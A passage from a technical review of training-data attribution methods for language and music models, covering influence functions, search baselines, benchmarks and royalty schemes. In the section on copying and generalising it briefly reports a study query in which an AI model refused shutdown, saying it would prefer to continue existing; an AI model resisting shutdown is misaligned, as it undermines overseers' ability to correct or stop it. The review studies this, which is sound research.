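One large source of error was that the formula assumes SGD, but developers train most modern models with AdamW, a version of Adam. AdamW keeps running averages of past gradients and of their squares, and uses them to set the direction and size of each step. Removing an example therefore alters later steps through these averages as well as through the parameters. Deng and colleagues derived a formula that includes both effects. The table compares the rank correlations at the highest and lowest learning rates they tried.

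| Model and learning rate | SGD formula | AdamW formula |
|---|---|---|
| Image classifier, 0.001 | 0.02 | 0.09 |
| Image classifier, 0.00001 | 0.53 | 0.79 |
| GPT-2, 0.0001 | 0.37 | 0.73 |
| GPT-2, 0.00001 | 0.48 | 0.84 |
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion parameters, 0.000006 | 0.16 | 0.28 |
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion parameters, 0.0000005 | 0.33 | 0.67 |

Using the correct optimiser improved the predictions in every case, but at high learning rates they could still be almost useless. The formula approximates a curved response with a straight line, so each training step adds an error. Larger steps increase that error, which accumulates over the rest of the run. In small image classifiers, predictions were almost perfect at every learning rate for examples used near the end of training, but much worse for examples used early.

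Developers who use influence scores to choose data during training face the same trade-off. Looking further ahead captures more of an example's effect but adds more error. In one image classifier, the best results came from looking 5 steps ahead at a learning rate of 0.01 and 25 steps ahead at 0.0001.

Deng and colleagues did not test MAGIC. MAGIC differentiates through the real optimiser, so it avoids the mismatch, but it also makes a straight-line prediction. Its high scores come from training procedures that Ilyas and Engstrom had made smooth, and they may not carry over to an unsmoothed run with a high learning rate.

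### Averaging over nearby models

Kreer, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution*, took another route, which needs neither the Hessian nor a record of the training run. They looked at many models with parameters close to the trained ones and asked whether the losses on two examples rise and fall together. The Bayesian influence of a training example $z$ on a query $z'$ is

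$$\text{BIF}(z, z') = -\text{Cov}\big(L(z, \theta),\ L(z', \theta)\big),$$

where the covariance is over the nearby models. Suppose four of them have losses of 1, 2, 3 and 4 on the training example and 2, 2, 4 and 4 on the query. The covariance is 1, so the influence is −1, which means that giving the example more weight should lower the query's loss.

The method finds nearby models by continuing training from the trained parameters, with random noise in each step and a pull back towards the starting point. It records the losses along the way. If the loss surface around the trained model has a simple enough shape, the result is close to the damped influence function, with the strength of the pull acting as the damping. The method can also capture more complicated shapes that a Hessian doesn't describe.

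On a CIFAR-10 classifier with 2 million parameters, Bayesian influence functions predicted the results of retraining about as well as EK-FAC but took five times as long. They did worse on a 14-million-parameter language model from Pythia, an open model family, fine-tuned on Wikipedia text. Their LDS was 0.11, compared with 0.22 for EK-FAC and 0.20 for gradient similarity, even though the researchers had searched widely for good sampling settings.

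The speed comparison reverses for larger models. On the largest Pythia models tested, with up to 2.8 billion parameters, the method scored 400 training sequences against 18 queries about 100 times faster than EK-FAC, which first has to estimate the curvature. The method can also score every pair of tokens at once, and in the 2.8-billion-parameter model it linked words with their translations, such as "She" and "elle". However, nobody has checked those scores by retraining. In conference slides, Kreer, Wu and colleagues (2026) reported that they had reached about 3 billion parameters and 50 million tokens, and listed the choice of sampling settings as an open problem.

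### When an example helps and when it harms

Because a Bayesian influence function works at any checkpoint, researchers can use it to see how an example's influence changes during training. Lee, Smith and colleagues did this in *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution* (October 2025), using a small network that learned the features of eight living things. The network first learned to tell animals from plants, then mammals from birds, and finally dogs from cats. While it was learning to tell animals from plants, the dog example improved its predictions for the sparrow, since both are animals. Once it began to separate mammals from birds, the same example made those predictions worse. When the researchers retrained the network without the dog, they found the same change from helping to harming.

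The researchers then removed the dog for only 100 passes through the data, starting at different points in a run of 10,000. Removing it after about 3,000 passes did the most harm to what the network was learning about the cat, while removing it after about 6,000 helped the most.

Language models showed similar changes. In a 14-million-parameter Pythia model, opening and closing brackets had a helpful influence on each other early in training, but this influence soon changed sign as the model learned to tell them apart. To test whether timing has a causal effect, Lee and colleagues trained a 3-million-parameter model and tracked when it learned to continue repeated patterns, such as predicting B after "A B … A". This ability normally appeared around step 7,000. Giving the relevant tokens four times their usual weight for 500 steps early in training delayed the ability or kept it from developing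 properly. Starting the extra weighting at step 4,000 or 5,000 made the ability appear sooner, as early as step 5,000. These models are tiny, so the experiments don't establish how strongly timing matters in large ones.

A single score for the whole run could hide such changes. If an example helps early and harms later, its contributions to a TracIn score may cancel out, leaving a total near zero. Lee and colleagues accept that this total can still reflect the example's overall effect, which may be all a developer needs to decide whether to keep the example. But a developer deciding when to introduce it would need a separate score for each stage.

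## Tests of whether influence scores find the right training data

Text search is a much simpler way to look for the training data behind an answer. It finds the documents most similar to the answer, on the assumption that these are the most likely to have influenced it. Search takes far less computation than influence scoring and usually doesn't need the model's parameters, so an influence method is only worth using if it does something search can't.

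### Searching for similar text

BM25, the formula Grosse and colleagues used as a filter, adds up a term for each word $w$ in the query $q$:

$$\text{BM25}(d,q)=\sum_{w\in q}\text{IDF}(w)\cdot\frac{f(w,d)\,(k+1)}{f(w,d)+k\,(1-b+b\,|d|/\bar\ell)}.$$

Here $f(w,d)$ is the number of times the word $w$ appears in document $d$, $|d|$ is the document's length, $\bar\ell$ is the average document length, and $k$ and $b$ are constants. If $n$ of the $N$ documents contain the word, its rarity weight is $\text{IDF}(w)=\ln\big(1+\frac{N-n+0.5}{n+0.5}\big)$. For example, if 2 of 1,000 documents contain "Carleton" and 200 contain "country", the weights are about 6.0 and 1.6. With $k=1.5$ and documents of average length, one mention of "Carleton" scores 6.0, while three mentions of "country" score 2.7.

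Unlike BM25, embedding search can match "doctor" with "physician" because it compares numerical summaries of meaning, as Bao and colleagues' filter did. Representation similarity takes these summaries from the internal state of the model being studied instead of from a separate model.

A third kind of search looks for exact matches. Liu, Blanton and colleagues (2025), in *OLMoTrace*, describe a tool of that name that searches all the training data of a 32-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model, about 3.2 billion documents and 4.6 trillion tokens. It relies on an index of every position in the data, sorted by the text that follows. To find the longest match for a passage that starts at a given word, the tool looks up where the passage would belong in this order. The longest match must be one of the two neighbouring entries, so a single lookup is enough. The tool then

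1. keeps the longest and most unusual matches, up to 5% of the number of tokens in the answer;
2. fetches up to ten documents for each match; and
3. ranks the documents with BM25.

On 98 conversations with answers averaging 458 tokens, the search took 4.46 seconds on average. A language model rated the relevance of the top document at 1.82 out of 3 on average. This rating measures relevance to the topic, and Liu and colleagues warn users not to treat the documents as causes of the answer.

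Small changes in wording can make exact matching fail. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) reports that renaming the variables in code splits it into short fragments that many documents share. After this renaming, OLMoTrace, which uses exact matching, ranked the true source of snippets longer than 15 tokens far lower than a rival method did. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) adds that exact matching works for memorised facts but can't explain how a model combined several sources in a translation, a poem or a chain of reasoning.

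### Documents that state a fact and documents that change the model

Fact tracing means finding the training documents that state or support a fact the model has produced. *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining* used it to compare search with TrackStar on 5,415 facts, such as which country Carleton College is in. The researchers tested both methods on 19.6 million Wikipedia sentences, an average of 2.5 of which stated each fact, and then on all the web texts used to pretrain their 8-billion-parameter model.

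They also used a tail-patch test to measure how much the retrieved documents affected the model. For each of the top ten documents, they trained the finished model for one more step on that document alone and recorded the change in the probability of the right answer. They then averaged the ten changes. The table shows how often at least one of the top ten documents stated the fact, and the tail-patch result in percentage points.

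| Method | Wikipedia: fact found | Wikipedia: tail-patch | Web: fact found | Web: tail-patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 77.3% | +0.41 | 84.5% | +0.83 |
| Embedding search (Gecko) | 79.4% | +0.31 | 82.6% | +0.54 |
| TrackStar | 49.6% | +0.90 | 51.5% | +2.11 |

Search was better at finding documents that state a fact, and TrackStar was better at finding documents that change the model's answer. Even the Wikipedia sentences known to state the facts raised the probability by only 0.52 points, less than the documents TrackStar found.

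A document can support an answer without stating it. For a question about a Dutch writer's native language, TrackStar's top result said he was born in Amsterdam. For moderately common facts, close to 40% of its top ten web texts stated the fact, and another 40% matched at least part of a name in the fact. Other results were noise, such as long or repetitive pages with little connection to the question.

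The tail-patch test measures the effect of adding a document to a finished model, which may differ from the effect of removing it before training. If the model already knows a fact well, another statement of it may change little, even if similar statements taught the model the fact. The test may also favour gradient methods over search, since a training step moves the parameters according to the document's gradient, which is close to what those methods calculate. Gradient methods can still do badly, however. On the web texts, a version of TrackStar without its curvature correction or its scaling of gradients to equal length scored only +0.04, because it often retrieved long, irrelevant texts with large gradients.

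### Training with and without a pattern

In November 2026, Sindlinger and colleagues used retraining to check where a model's knowledge came from. They trained GPT-2-type models on 68 million to 5.6 billion tokens, then trained matching models without the sentences that contained a particular grammatical pattern or supported a particular fact. They kept only the test cases that the original model got right and the retrained model got wrong, and checked whether influence scores identified the removed sentences.

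Each grammatical test paired a correct sentence with an incorrect one that differed only in the pattern. The researchers ranked a sample of about 5 million training sentences by their influence on the correct version minus their influence on the incorrect one. Precision is the share of a method's top ten sentences that contained the target. The table covers only the models trained on the most data and gives the highest precision any influence method reached.

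| Target | Correct and incorrect versions | Best precision | BM25 by comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| "There" with a quantifier | There are few cars / There are all cars | 86% | Lower |
| Word order in questions | Which girls ran? / Which ran girls? | Up to 51% | About equal |
| Words that need a negative | I'm not playing anymore / I'm playing anymore | Up to 51% | Lower |
| Reflexive pronouns | The boy hurt himself / The boy hurt herself | 30% | 100% |
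| Facts, model trained on mixed text | Paris is in France / Paris is in Germany | 35% | Lower |
| Facts, model trained on Wikipedia | Paris is in France / Paris is in Germany | 26% | Lower |

BM25 gets a perfect score for reflexive pronouns, probably because that test is easy for a word search. The two sentences differ only in "himself" and "herself", so the search only has to find the right pronoun. With facts, the subtraction hurts BM25 because "Paris" cancels out, so any sentence that mentions France scores about as well as one that mentions both France and Paris.

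Many of the other sentences that influence methods retrieved were still relevant. For example, "The boy hurt his knee" has no reflexive pronoun, but it links "boy" with a masculine pronoun. For facts in the Wikipedia model, the researchers examined the top ten sentences from K-FAC, one of the three influence methods they tested. Only 19% mentioned both names in the fact, while 66% mentioned just one. Some sentences contained only the wording of the relation, such as "capital of", with a different place or none. About 22% were fragments without a full verb, such as "Buenos Aires, October 23." The researchers attribute this to scaling gradients to equal length, which gives a single name in a very short text a lot of weight.

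Precision for facts was low partly because the researchers counted only sentences that mentioned both names as correct when they scored the rankings. To make the filtered model forget a fact, they had removed those sentences and also sentences that mentioned only one of the names, unless that name was very common. Some of the apparent misses may therefore have helped to teach the fact.

Facts were also hard to remove. Filtering lowered the Wikipedia model's accuracy from 20.5% to 17.3% on facts with enough support in its training data. Only 261 of these 3,221 facts met the condition for the test. By contrast, removing sentences with words that need a negative lowered accuracy on that pattern from 86% to 54%, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

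K-FAC was the best influence method for all four grammatical patterns, TrackStar was the best for facts, and gradient similarity was the worst overall. These tests subtracted the influence on an incorrect version of each sentence, but in ordinary use nobody supplies an incorrect version. Ranking by influence on the correct sentence alone gave similar results for facts, "there" sentences and questions, but not for reflexive pronouns or words that need a negative. The researchers trained each model only once, so they couldn't measure how much the results vary between training runs.

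### Made-up facts and diluted evidence

It is much clearer which training documents taught a model a fact when researchers invent the fact themselves. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model on facts that exist nowhere else. In one task, each fictional function always returned the same value. In another, fictional rules sent objects to different queues depending on a single attribute, such as whether a vehicle had stalled. The test questions used wording that did not appear in the training documents. For a fact taught by $N$ documents, the researchers measured recall as the share of those documents that appeared in the top $N$ results.

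Their benchmark, CATT, lets them change one feature of the data at a time. With 50 functions, increasing the number of documents per fact from 1 to 50 lowered TRAK's recall from about 0.9 to below 0.1, and EK-FAC's from 0.70 to 0.45. The other gradient methods stayed below 0.35 throughout. When the researchers added irrelevant documents that copied the format of the questions, TRAK's recall fell to nearly zero. BM25 did well because the function names were distinctive.

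Some of this decline may be correct, because leave-one-out effects are small when many documents contain the same fact. Yu and colleagues found another cause, which they call dilution. Most gradient methods average over all the tokens in a document, but only a few of them may express the fact.

The ordinary training loss makes this worse. If the model gives a token the probability $p$, the loss is $-\log p$. The researchers compared it with the negative log-odds, $-\log\frac{p}{1-p}$. The two gradients are

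$$\nabla(-\log p)=-\frac{\nabla p}{p}
\qquad\text{and}\qquad
\nabla\left(-\log\frac{p}{1-p}\right)=-\frac{\nabla p}{p(1-p)},$$

so the ordinary gradient is $(1-p)$ times the other one. At $p=0.5$ it is half as large, and at $p=0.99$ it is only a hundredth as large. Once the model has learned a fact well, the tokens that state it almost disappear from the influence score.

The researchers therefore switched to the negative log-odds and averaged only the highest-scoring tokens in each document. If 5 tokens in a relevant 200-token document score 10 and the rest score 0, the document averages 0.25 and ranks below an irrelevant one whose tokens all score 0.3. Averaging only the top five tokens gives scores of 10 and 0.3, so the relevant document ranks higher.

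In a test of gradient similarity that used 50 documents per fact and included misleading documents, keeping only the top ten tokens raised recall from 0.01 to 0.30. Changing the loss alone raised it to 0.35, and making both changes raised it to 1.00. Across all versions of the benchmark, making both changes raised recall for all six methods. The smallest gain was 35 percentage points, for TrackStar, and the largest was 72, for gradient similarity.

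The researchers also tested the changes on an older fact-tracing dataset. They removed the documents that each method ranked highest, retrained the model, and measured how far its accuracy fell. When they removed the most documents, accuracy fell by 8% with TRAK's original ranking and by 40% with the new loss. With both changes, the drop grew from 30% to 46% for EK-FAC and from 7% to 23% for gradient similarity. Nearly all of the improvement came from the loss, since keeping only the top ten tokens changed the results by at most six points. The best number of tokens to keep also varied between tasks, and a developer without known sources would have no direct way to choose it.

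Changing the loss to the negative log-odds improves predictions about retraining, even though the model never trained on that loss. This may be because the documents taught the fact when $p$ was still low and their gradients were large, but the methods usually measure those gradients after training, when $p$ is high.

### Practical tasks

*DATE-LM* (Jiao, Pan and colleagues, 2025) compared influence methods with simpler alternatives on three practical tasks, and no method was best on all three.

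In the first task, each method chose training documents, and the researchers continued pretraining a partly trained 1-billion-parameter model on them. Average accuracy on seven benchmarks differed only slightly. It was 49.8% with random documents, 50.3% with either gradient similarity or BM25, and 50.6% with a classifier that rates how educational a text is. Gradient similarity took 11 times as much computation in total as random selection, while the classifier took only 7% more than random selection.

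The second task was to find fewer than 100 unsafe examples among 10,000 harmless ones. The score was the area under the precision-recall curve, which is 1 for a perfect ranking. With an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model, representation similarity scored 0.989 and LESS, a gradient method, scored 0.627. When the researchers added examples in which an assistant refuses a harmful request, these scores fell to 0.585 and 0.372. Both methods often misclassified the refusals as unsafe because their style resembled that of the unsafe examples. The score of WildGuard, a model trained to detect unsafe text, fell only from 0.827 to 0.817.

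The third task was fact tracing with less help from shared words. Jiao and colleagues replaced names in the supporting documents with related but incorrect ones, such as "Google" for "Microsoft". On the same Llama model, BM25 ranked 31% of the supporting documents in its top 50. Representation similarity and gradient similarity each ranked about 63% in the top 50 when the gradients were scaled to equal length. Without scaling, gradient similarity ranked only 23% there.

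### Deleting, upweighting and rewriting influential examples

A developer may want to use influence scores to change a model's behaviour. In *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, Luo, Wang and colleagues (September 2026) tested whether this works on four models of 1 to 7 billion parameters. The behaviour was declining to answer questions that have no reliable answer. They used EK-FAC to estimate how much each fine-tuning example influenced 300 such refusals. They then selected the 2.5% of examples that should most encourage the behaviour and the 2.5% that should most discourage it. Finally, they retrained each model after deleting the selected examples, doubling their weight, or keeping the questions but rewriting the answers.

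Deletion and doubling had weak, unstable effects that sometimes went in the wrong direction, and trying other weights did not produce a consistent pattern. Rewriting the answers as refusals made the models decline more often, and rewriting them to encourage answering made the models decline less often. Both effects were larger than those from rewriting randomly chosen examples.

They repeated the experiment on refusals of dangerous requests, using a 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model. The table shows its scores on HarmBench, a benchmark of harmful requests, where a higher score means a safer model. The selected examples are those that should most encourage refusal. The model scored 0.841 without any change to the data.

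| Change to the examples | Selected by influence | Selected at random |
|---|---|---|
| Delete | 0.825 | 0.806 |
| Double the weight | 0.816 | 0.853 |
| Rewrite to encourage refusal | 0.859 | 0.844 |
| Rewrite to discourage refusal | 0.416 | 0.631 |

Rewriting randomly chosen examples did considerable damage too, so only part of the effect came from the choice of examples. Rewriting the selected answers to encourage refusal also made the model do worse on XSTest, which checks whether a model wrongly refuses harmless requests. Its score fell from 0.516 to 0.252.

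These results are evidence against using influence scores to predict the effect of removing a small share of fine-tuning data, even though influence functions are designed to predict the effect of changing an example's weight in training. The scores were more useful for choosing which examples to rewrite. Many of the selected examples involved unanswerable questions, and some had answers that should have been refusals. Deleting such an answer may do little if other examples teach the same behaviour, but rewriting it trains the model on a different response.

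### Why benchmarks rank the methods differently

Two versions of the same test can give opposite results. Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues (2026) found in *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization* that BM25 beat TrackStar on a tail-patch test, whereas TrackStar's developers had found the opposite.

They were testing their own method, which starts from the generated text. They trained one copy of the model for ten steps to make the text more likely, and another for ten steps to make it less likely. A training example's score is the absolute difference between its losses under the two copies. Swapping the training example and the generated text in the influence formula, $\nabla L(z')^\top H^{-1}\nabla L(z)$, gives the same number, so the effect of the text on the example can stand in for the effect of the example on the text.

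The researchers trained small GPT-2-type models on Wikipedia abstracts and on books from Project Gutenberg. They ran one more training step on the ten examples each method ranked highest and measured how much the probability of the generated text changed, as a percentage of its original value.

| Method | Wikipedia | Books |
|---|---|---|
| Random examples | 8.8 | 50.0 |
| TrackStar | 8.9 | 56.2 |
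| BM25 | 57.0 | 103.0 |
| Embedding search (Gecko) | 29.9 | 215.8 |
| Bidirectional optimisation | 77.7 | 355.1 |

Unlike the original, this test counts increases and decreases equally, so a document that makes the text less likely can improve a method's score. It also uses ten documents in one step, and whole sentences instead of short factual answers. Berdoz and colleagues left out the part of TrackStar that adjusts for features common to all the queries, and their models were much smaller. They also retrained without the top examples for four passages from the books model, and the loss rose most when they removed the examples their own method had chosen. That supports their method, but four passages are too few to settle how the methods rank.

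Test results also depend on the number of candidate documents. TrackStar's developers measured TRAK's mean reciprocal rank, which gives 1 when the first result is correct, 0.5 when the first correct result is second, and so on. TRAK scored 0.401 when picking out the supporting sentences from among 300 distractors, but 0.001 when searching all 19.6 million sentences. They traced most of the failure to the loss that TRAK differentiates and to TRAK's lack of gradient scaling. Versions of a method that share a name can therefore get very different results.

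BM25 tends to do best when the question and the source share a rare name, as they do in Wikipedia facts and in CATT's fictional functions. It does worse than other methods when the benchmark removes this overlap, as DATE-LM does. Representation similarity was among the best methods for facts in DATE-LM but weak throughout CATT, and the reason is less clear. As Yu and colleagues point out, the earlier benchmarks differ in data, questions and tasks at once, so comparing their results can't isolate the cause.

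The benchmarks also use different definitions of a correct result. BM25 will often find a document that states a given fact, which is enough for someone who needs a source to cite. But that document may have had little effect on the model, so someone deciding what training data to delete needs a method that has passed a retraining test on similar data.

### Crediting songs in generated music

These differences matter to musicians because some proposals would use attribution to decide payments. *Computational Copyright* (2023) recommends royalties based on how much a creator's data contributes to generated music. Existing tools use similarity, estimated influence, or the share of the training data that each owner supplied.

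*Exploring Musical Roots* (2024) measures similarity, using audio embeddings to search for training clips that resemble the output of VampNet, a music model trained on 795,000 songs. It assumes that a near-copy is a sign of influence, which is reasonable for copies but less so for other similar songs. *Functional Dependency beyond Similarity* (Han, Liu and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier findings that similarity and estimated influence agree on the most influential music but match poorly on average, and that some similar pieces have a negative influence.

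In *TrueMuse*, Yu and Liu (2026) measured how well similarity search finds known sources. They fine-tuned three music generators on small sets of clips that shared a melody, instrument, musician or genre. They then generated new tracks and searched for the source clips among 228,000 unrelated ones. They compared four audio encoders, the models that produce the embeddings used in the search. The best encoder placed an average of 40% of the source clips in its top ten results, and the worst placed 13%. Results also depended on which of these traits the clips shared.

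| What the source clips represent | Share found in the top ten |
|---|---|
| Instrument | 47% |
| Musician | 31% |
| Melody | 24% |
| Genre | 10% |

The share of clips found also depended on the generator. It was 49% for Stable Audio Open and 14% for AudioLDM2. Training an extra layer to match generated tracks with their sources raised the best encoder's result from 40% to 44%. With the extra layer, using six clips per set instead of three lowered the average result from 31% to 21%. A commercial generator may learn from hundreds of thousands of songs, so finding the sources of its tracks is probably harder. The benchmark also doesn't measure how much each source clip influenced a track, which a payment system would need.

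Han and colleagues studied influence in two families of music generators, fine-tuned on 30,000 ten-second clips. They found that some clips scored highly for almost every generated track. To separate this general influence from the rest, they split each score into three parts:

$$z_{it}=z_i^{\text{global}}+z_{i,c(t)}^{\text{group}}+z_{it}^{\text{specific}}.$$

The global part is clip $i$'s average score over all generated tracks. The group part is its average score over tracks with similar patterns of influence, minus the global part. The specific part is what remains of its score for track $t$. Suppose a clip scores 4 and 2 for two tracks in one group, and 1 and 1 for two tracks in another. Its global part is 2, and its average for the first group is 3, so its group part there is 1. That leaves a specific part of 1 for the first track, which is only a quarter of the clip's score of 4.

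The global part accounted for 1% to 4% of the variation in TRAK's scores, but up to 65% of the variation in TracIn's. Chance alone would give about 0.2%. If a company paid according to the total score, some clips would earn money from nearly every track, and how much they earned would depend heavily on the method.

To test whether the three parts reflect real influence, the researchers ranked clips by each part, using both TRAK and gradient similarity, then removed the top 10% and retrained. In every case, removing these clips made the tracks they should have affected less likely than removing random clips did. Some of the tests measured this change relative to other tracks. The average differences were small, between about 0.0007 and 0.023 in log-probability per token. These results support the rankings of large groups of clips, but they don't establish that a single clip's score is accurate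 enough to determine a payment.

*ARIA* (2026) found a more extreme version of the same problem in an audio model, where some attribution methods gave results that hardly depended on the query. Its diagnostic checks ranked four attribution methods in the correct order on a model of written music, where the sources were known. Retraining the audio model to confirm the results would have taken too much compute.

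Sony is developing an unlearning method, which Sony AI's *Protecting Creators Rights in the Age of AI* presents as a way to find which training data influenced a generated song. Unlearning methods adjust the model to forget the generated song, then look for training songs on which the model's performance has changed. *Training data attribution in diffusion models via mirrored unlearning and noise-consistent skew* (2026) warns that existing versions rely on approximations and are sensitive to their settings. Yu and Liu did not test Sony's method because its code was not public.

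The method also needs access to the model. According to Complete Music Update (2026), when an AI developer doesn't cooperate, Sony's technology instead measures how similar the generated music is to existing music. The same article says there is a fairly big gap between the headline about the technology and what the research paper demonstrates.

Several start-ups already sell attribution services. Water & Music's *How music AI attribution actually works* reports that Musical AI, Sureel and Soundverse promise to track influence within the model. Neither TrueMuse nor the retraining experiments by Han and colleagues tested these products, so their results are weak evidence of how accurate the products are. LANDR, Source Audio and Lemonaide divide payments according to how much each owner contributed to the dataset. This does not require an accurate influence score, but a song earns the same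 share whether or not it affected the generated track.

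## What influence scores have shown about language models

Influence scores can help show whether a language model's answer repeats a passage it memorised or draws on something more general it learned. In the first case, a few near-copies of the passage should have most of the influence. In the second, the influence should come from many texts that share a theme or method with the answer.

### Copying and generalising

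In 2023, Grosse and colleagues compared four pretrained models with 810 million to 52 billion parameters. For most of their analyses they scanned at least 10 million sequences of 512 tokens, or about 5 billion tokens. A score of 1 means that one more copy of a sequence in the training data would raise the log-probability of the whole answer by 1, which multiplies its probability by about 2.7.

For the eight queries researchers plotted on the largest model, no sequence scored above 1 and few scored above 0.1. Raising an answer's probability from one in a million to near certainty means increasing its log-probability by about 14, which would take 140 sequences that score 0.1 each. They concluded that the model had learned these answers from many sequences.

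Influence was still spread very unevenly across training sequences. In the 22-billion-parameter model, the top 1% of sequences accounted for 12% to 52% of the total positive influence, depending on the query. The highest scores roughly followed a power law, in which each doubling of the score divides the number of sequences above it by the same factor. A few sequences therefore score far higher than the rest, and a search of only part of the data can easily miss some of the most influential ones.

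The researchers tested whether the method could detect copying by using six famous passages, including the Gettysburg Address. The training sequences with the highest influence scores always contained the exact passage. In ordinary answers from an AI assistant, they found no clear case of a copied sentence or of a paragraph that followed the ideas of a training text, but they could not rule out subtler memorisation.

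The kind of training text with the most influence changed with the size of the model. In one query, the assistant refused to be shut down, writing that it would prefer "to continue existing and learning". For the smallest model, the top 20 sequences only shared short strings of words with this answer. One was a news report about a government that had "no right to continue existing". For the largest model, the top sequence was a science fiction scene in which a computer called Hal pleads with a human crew to stay. For an arithmetic problem about selling clips, the influential text included a court case about lift clips in the smallest model and worked mathematics in the largest.

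These examples may make the results look tidier than they were. The researchers usually skipped sequences in which a handful of tokens had nearly all the influence, because such sequences often seemed irrelevant. They did not know whether that influence was real or an error.

In larger models, English training text also had more influence on queries in other languages. The researchers translated two queries into Korean and Turkish, then scored the ten English sequences that had ranked highest for each original query. These sequences had almost no influence on the translated queries in the smallest model, but their influence grew with model size.

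Influence depended heavily on word order. The researchers invented a fact, that the first president of the Republic of Astrobia was Zorald Pfaff, and prompted the model for the name. Made-up training sequences that mentioned the office before the name had a strong influence, even when the wording varied. When the name came first, influence fell to the low level of a sequence that contained the name but not the office. The researchers suggest that a model's lower layers process the preceding words and its upper layers form detailed predictions, so learning a fact in one direction does not necessarily teach it in the other.

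Grosse and colleagues did not confirm any of these findings by removing data and retraining. They judged their scores against the PBRF, which covers only small changes around a finished model, so a full training run might still teach a model to reverse a fact. They studied only pretrained models, and only the multilayer perceptron layers. All four models were smaller than the one that produced the assistant's answers.

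### Procedures and facts

In *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024) asked whether models solve mathematical problems by retrieving answers from their training data. They studied two of Cohere's Command R models, with 7 and 35 billion parameters. They used EK-FAC to score 5 million pretraining documents (about 2.5 billion tokens), sampled evenly across training.

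Each model answered 40 factual questions and 40 reasoning questions. For the reasoning questions, both models calculated the slope of a line between two points. The smaller model also did two-step arithmetic, and the larger one solved linear equations. The researchers chose tasks on which the models were right at least 80% of the time.

In three of the four combinations of model and task, a document that influenced one reasoning question tended to have a similar influence on others of the same type with different numbers. Most pairs of factual questions showed no such correlation. To test whether similar wording explained the pattern, the researchers used control questions that looked like the reasoning questions but required no reasoning. These mostly showed no correlation, although some of the original correlation seemed to come from how the models laid out their steps.

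They then looked for answers and methods among the most influential documents.

| What the researchers looked for | 7 billion parameters | 35 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Answer to a factual question, in the top 500 documents | 55% of questions | 30% of questions |
| Answer to a reasoning question, in the top 500 | 7.4% | 0% |
| Method for calculating a slope, in the top 100 | 16 of 20 slope questions | 20 of 20 |

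The larger model's factual questions were more obscure, which may explain its lower figure. For the slope questions, the methods appeared as formulas or code. Documents from StackExchange, a group of question-and-answer websites, appeared near the top of the reasoning rankings about ten times as often as expected by chance.

Individual documents usually had less influence on reasoning than on facts, after adjusting for how much information each answer contained. Ruis and colleagues take this as further evidence that the models learned general procedures. For the larger model, however, influence was slightly more concentrated in the top documents for reasoning than for facts. One might expect the opposite if reasoning draws on a broader range of documents. The difference could be noise, since the top document for the most extreme question was unrelated to that question.

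The models might instead rely on rare documents that contain the answers but were not among the 5 million sampled. Ruis and colleagues consider this unlikely, partly because the sample contained answers to individual steps for 13 of the 20 arithmetic questions, and the documents with those answers ranked below the top 500.

They did not test the pretraining result by retraining, but in a separate experiment they fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model on 8,000 reading-comprehension examples and retrained it after removing 2,000 of them. Accuracy fell to 38% when they removed the most influential examples, compared with 43% when they chose examples by gradient similarity and 57% when they chose at random. This supports using the scores to find data that affect accuracy, but it provides little evidence about how pretraining produces reasoning. Sindlinger and colleagues point out that such pretraining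 studies had not explicitly verified that high-scoring examples have the properties relevant to the model's behaviour.

### Grammar without direct examples

Retraining is more practical with small models. *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (Dai, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) used 67-million-parameter models to study how a model learns a grammatical pattern from sentences that do not contain it. Linguists call such sentences indirect evidence. *Can Language Models Induce Grammatical Knowledge from Indirect Evidence?* (2024) defines indirect evidence as information from which a learner has to infer what is grammatical, whereas direct evidence shows the pattern itself.

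The researchers trained five models, with different starting values, on 2.4 million sentences from Wikipedia. They tested 15 patterns using pairs of sentences, one grammatical and one not. If $m$ is the log-probability of the correct sentence minus that of the incorrect one, the measured behaviour was the average of

$$-\log \sigma(m), \qquad \sigma(m) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-m}}.$$

The gradient of this loss gives each pair a weight of $\sigma(-m)$. A pair where the model favours neither option has $m = 0$ and a weight of 0.5, while one it gets right with $m = 4$ has a weight of only 0.018. The scores therefore mostly reflect patterns the model has not learned firmly.

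For each pattern, they

1. ranked all the training sentences by influence, using EK-FAC;
2. used hand-written rules to exclude sentences that contained the pattern;
3. removed the 60,000 most influential sentences that remained, about 2.5% of the data; and
4. retrained from the same starting values and tested the new model on pairs they had not used for the ranking.

For all 15 patterns in all five models, accuracy fell further than it did after removing random sentences of similar length and word frequency. The extra drop ranged from 3.2 to 44.4 percentage points, with a median of about 12. Removing sentences chosen by BM25 lowered accuracy less, and so did removing 60,000 direct examples of the pattern, which was possible for five patterns. In those five cases, the remaining direct examples may have been enough to teach the pattern.

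Removing the sentences that were influential for one pattern lowered accuracy on that pattern by a median of 11.4 points, compared with 0.3 for other patterns. The influential sentences had few words in common with the test sentences but often shared part of their structure. One test used sentences such as "A lot of patients who can sell some couch didn't investigate themselves", in which the model must link "themselves" to "patients" across a clause. One influential sentence for this test was "Several of ESPN's personalities also portray themselves", which has the same kind of link but no clause in between.

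Some of the largest drops were for patterns the models had barely learned. On one type of question, the original models were right only 31% of the time, below the 50% expected from guessing. In such cases, removing the sentences may only have changed how the models responded to the test's fixed templates. The researchers did not check by hand how many direct examples their rules had missed. The retraining supports the choice of sentences as a group but doesn't show that the scores predict the size of the effect.

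Sindlinger and colleagues describe how *Can Language Models Induce Grammatical Knowledge from Indirect Evidence?* added invented words to the training data, in sentences that gave either direct or indirect evidence about their grammar. The models learned from the direct evidence but failed to generalise from the indirect evidence. This experiment tested whether a model can extend a pattern to a new word, while Dai and colleagues asked which existing sentences support the pattern.

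### Tracing a trait instead of one answer

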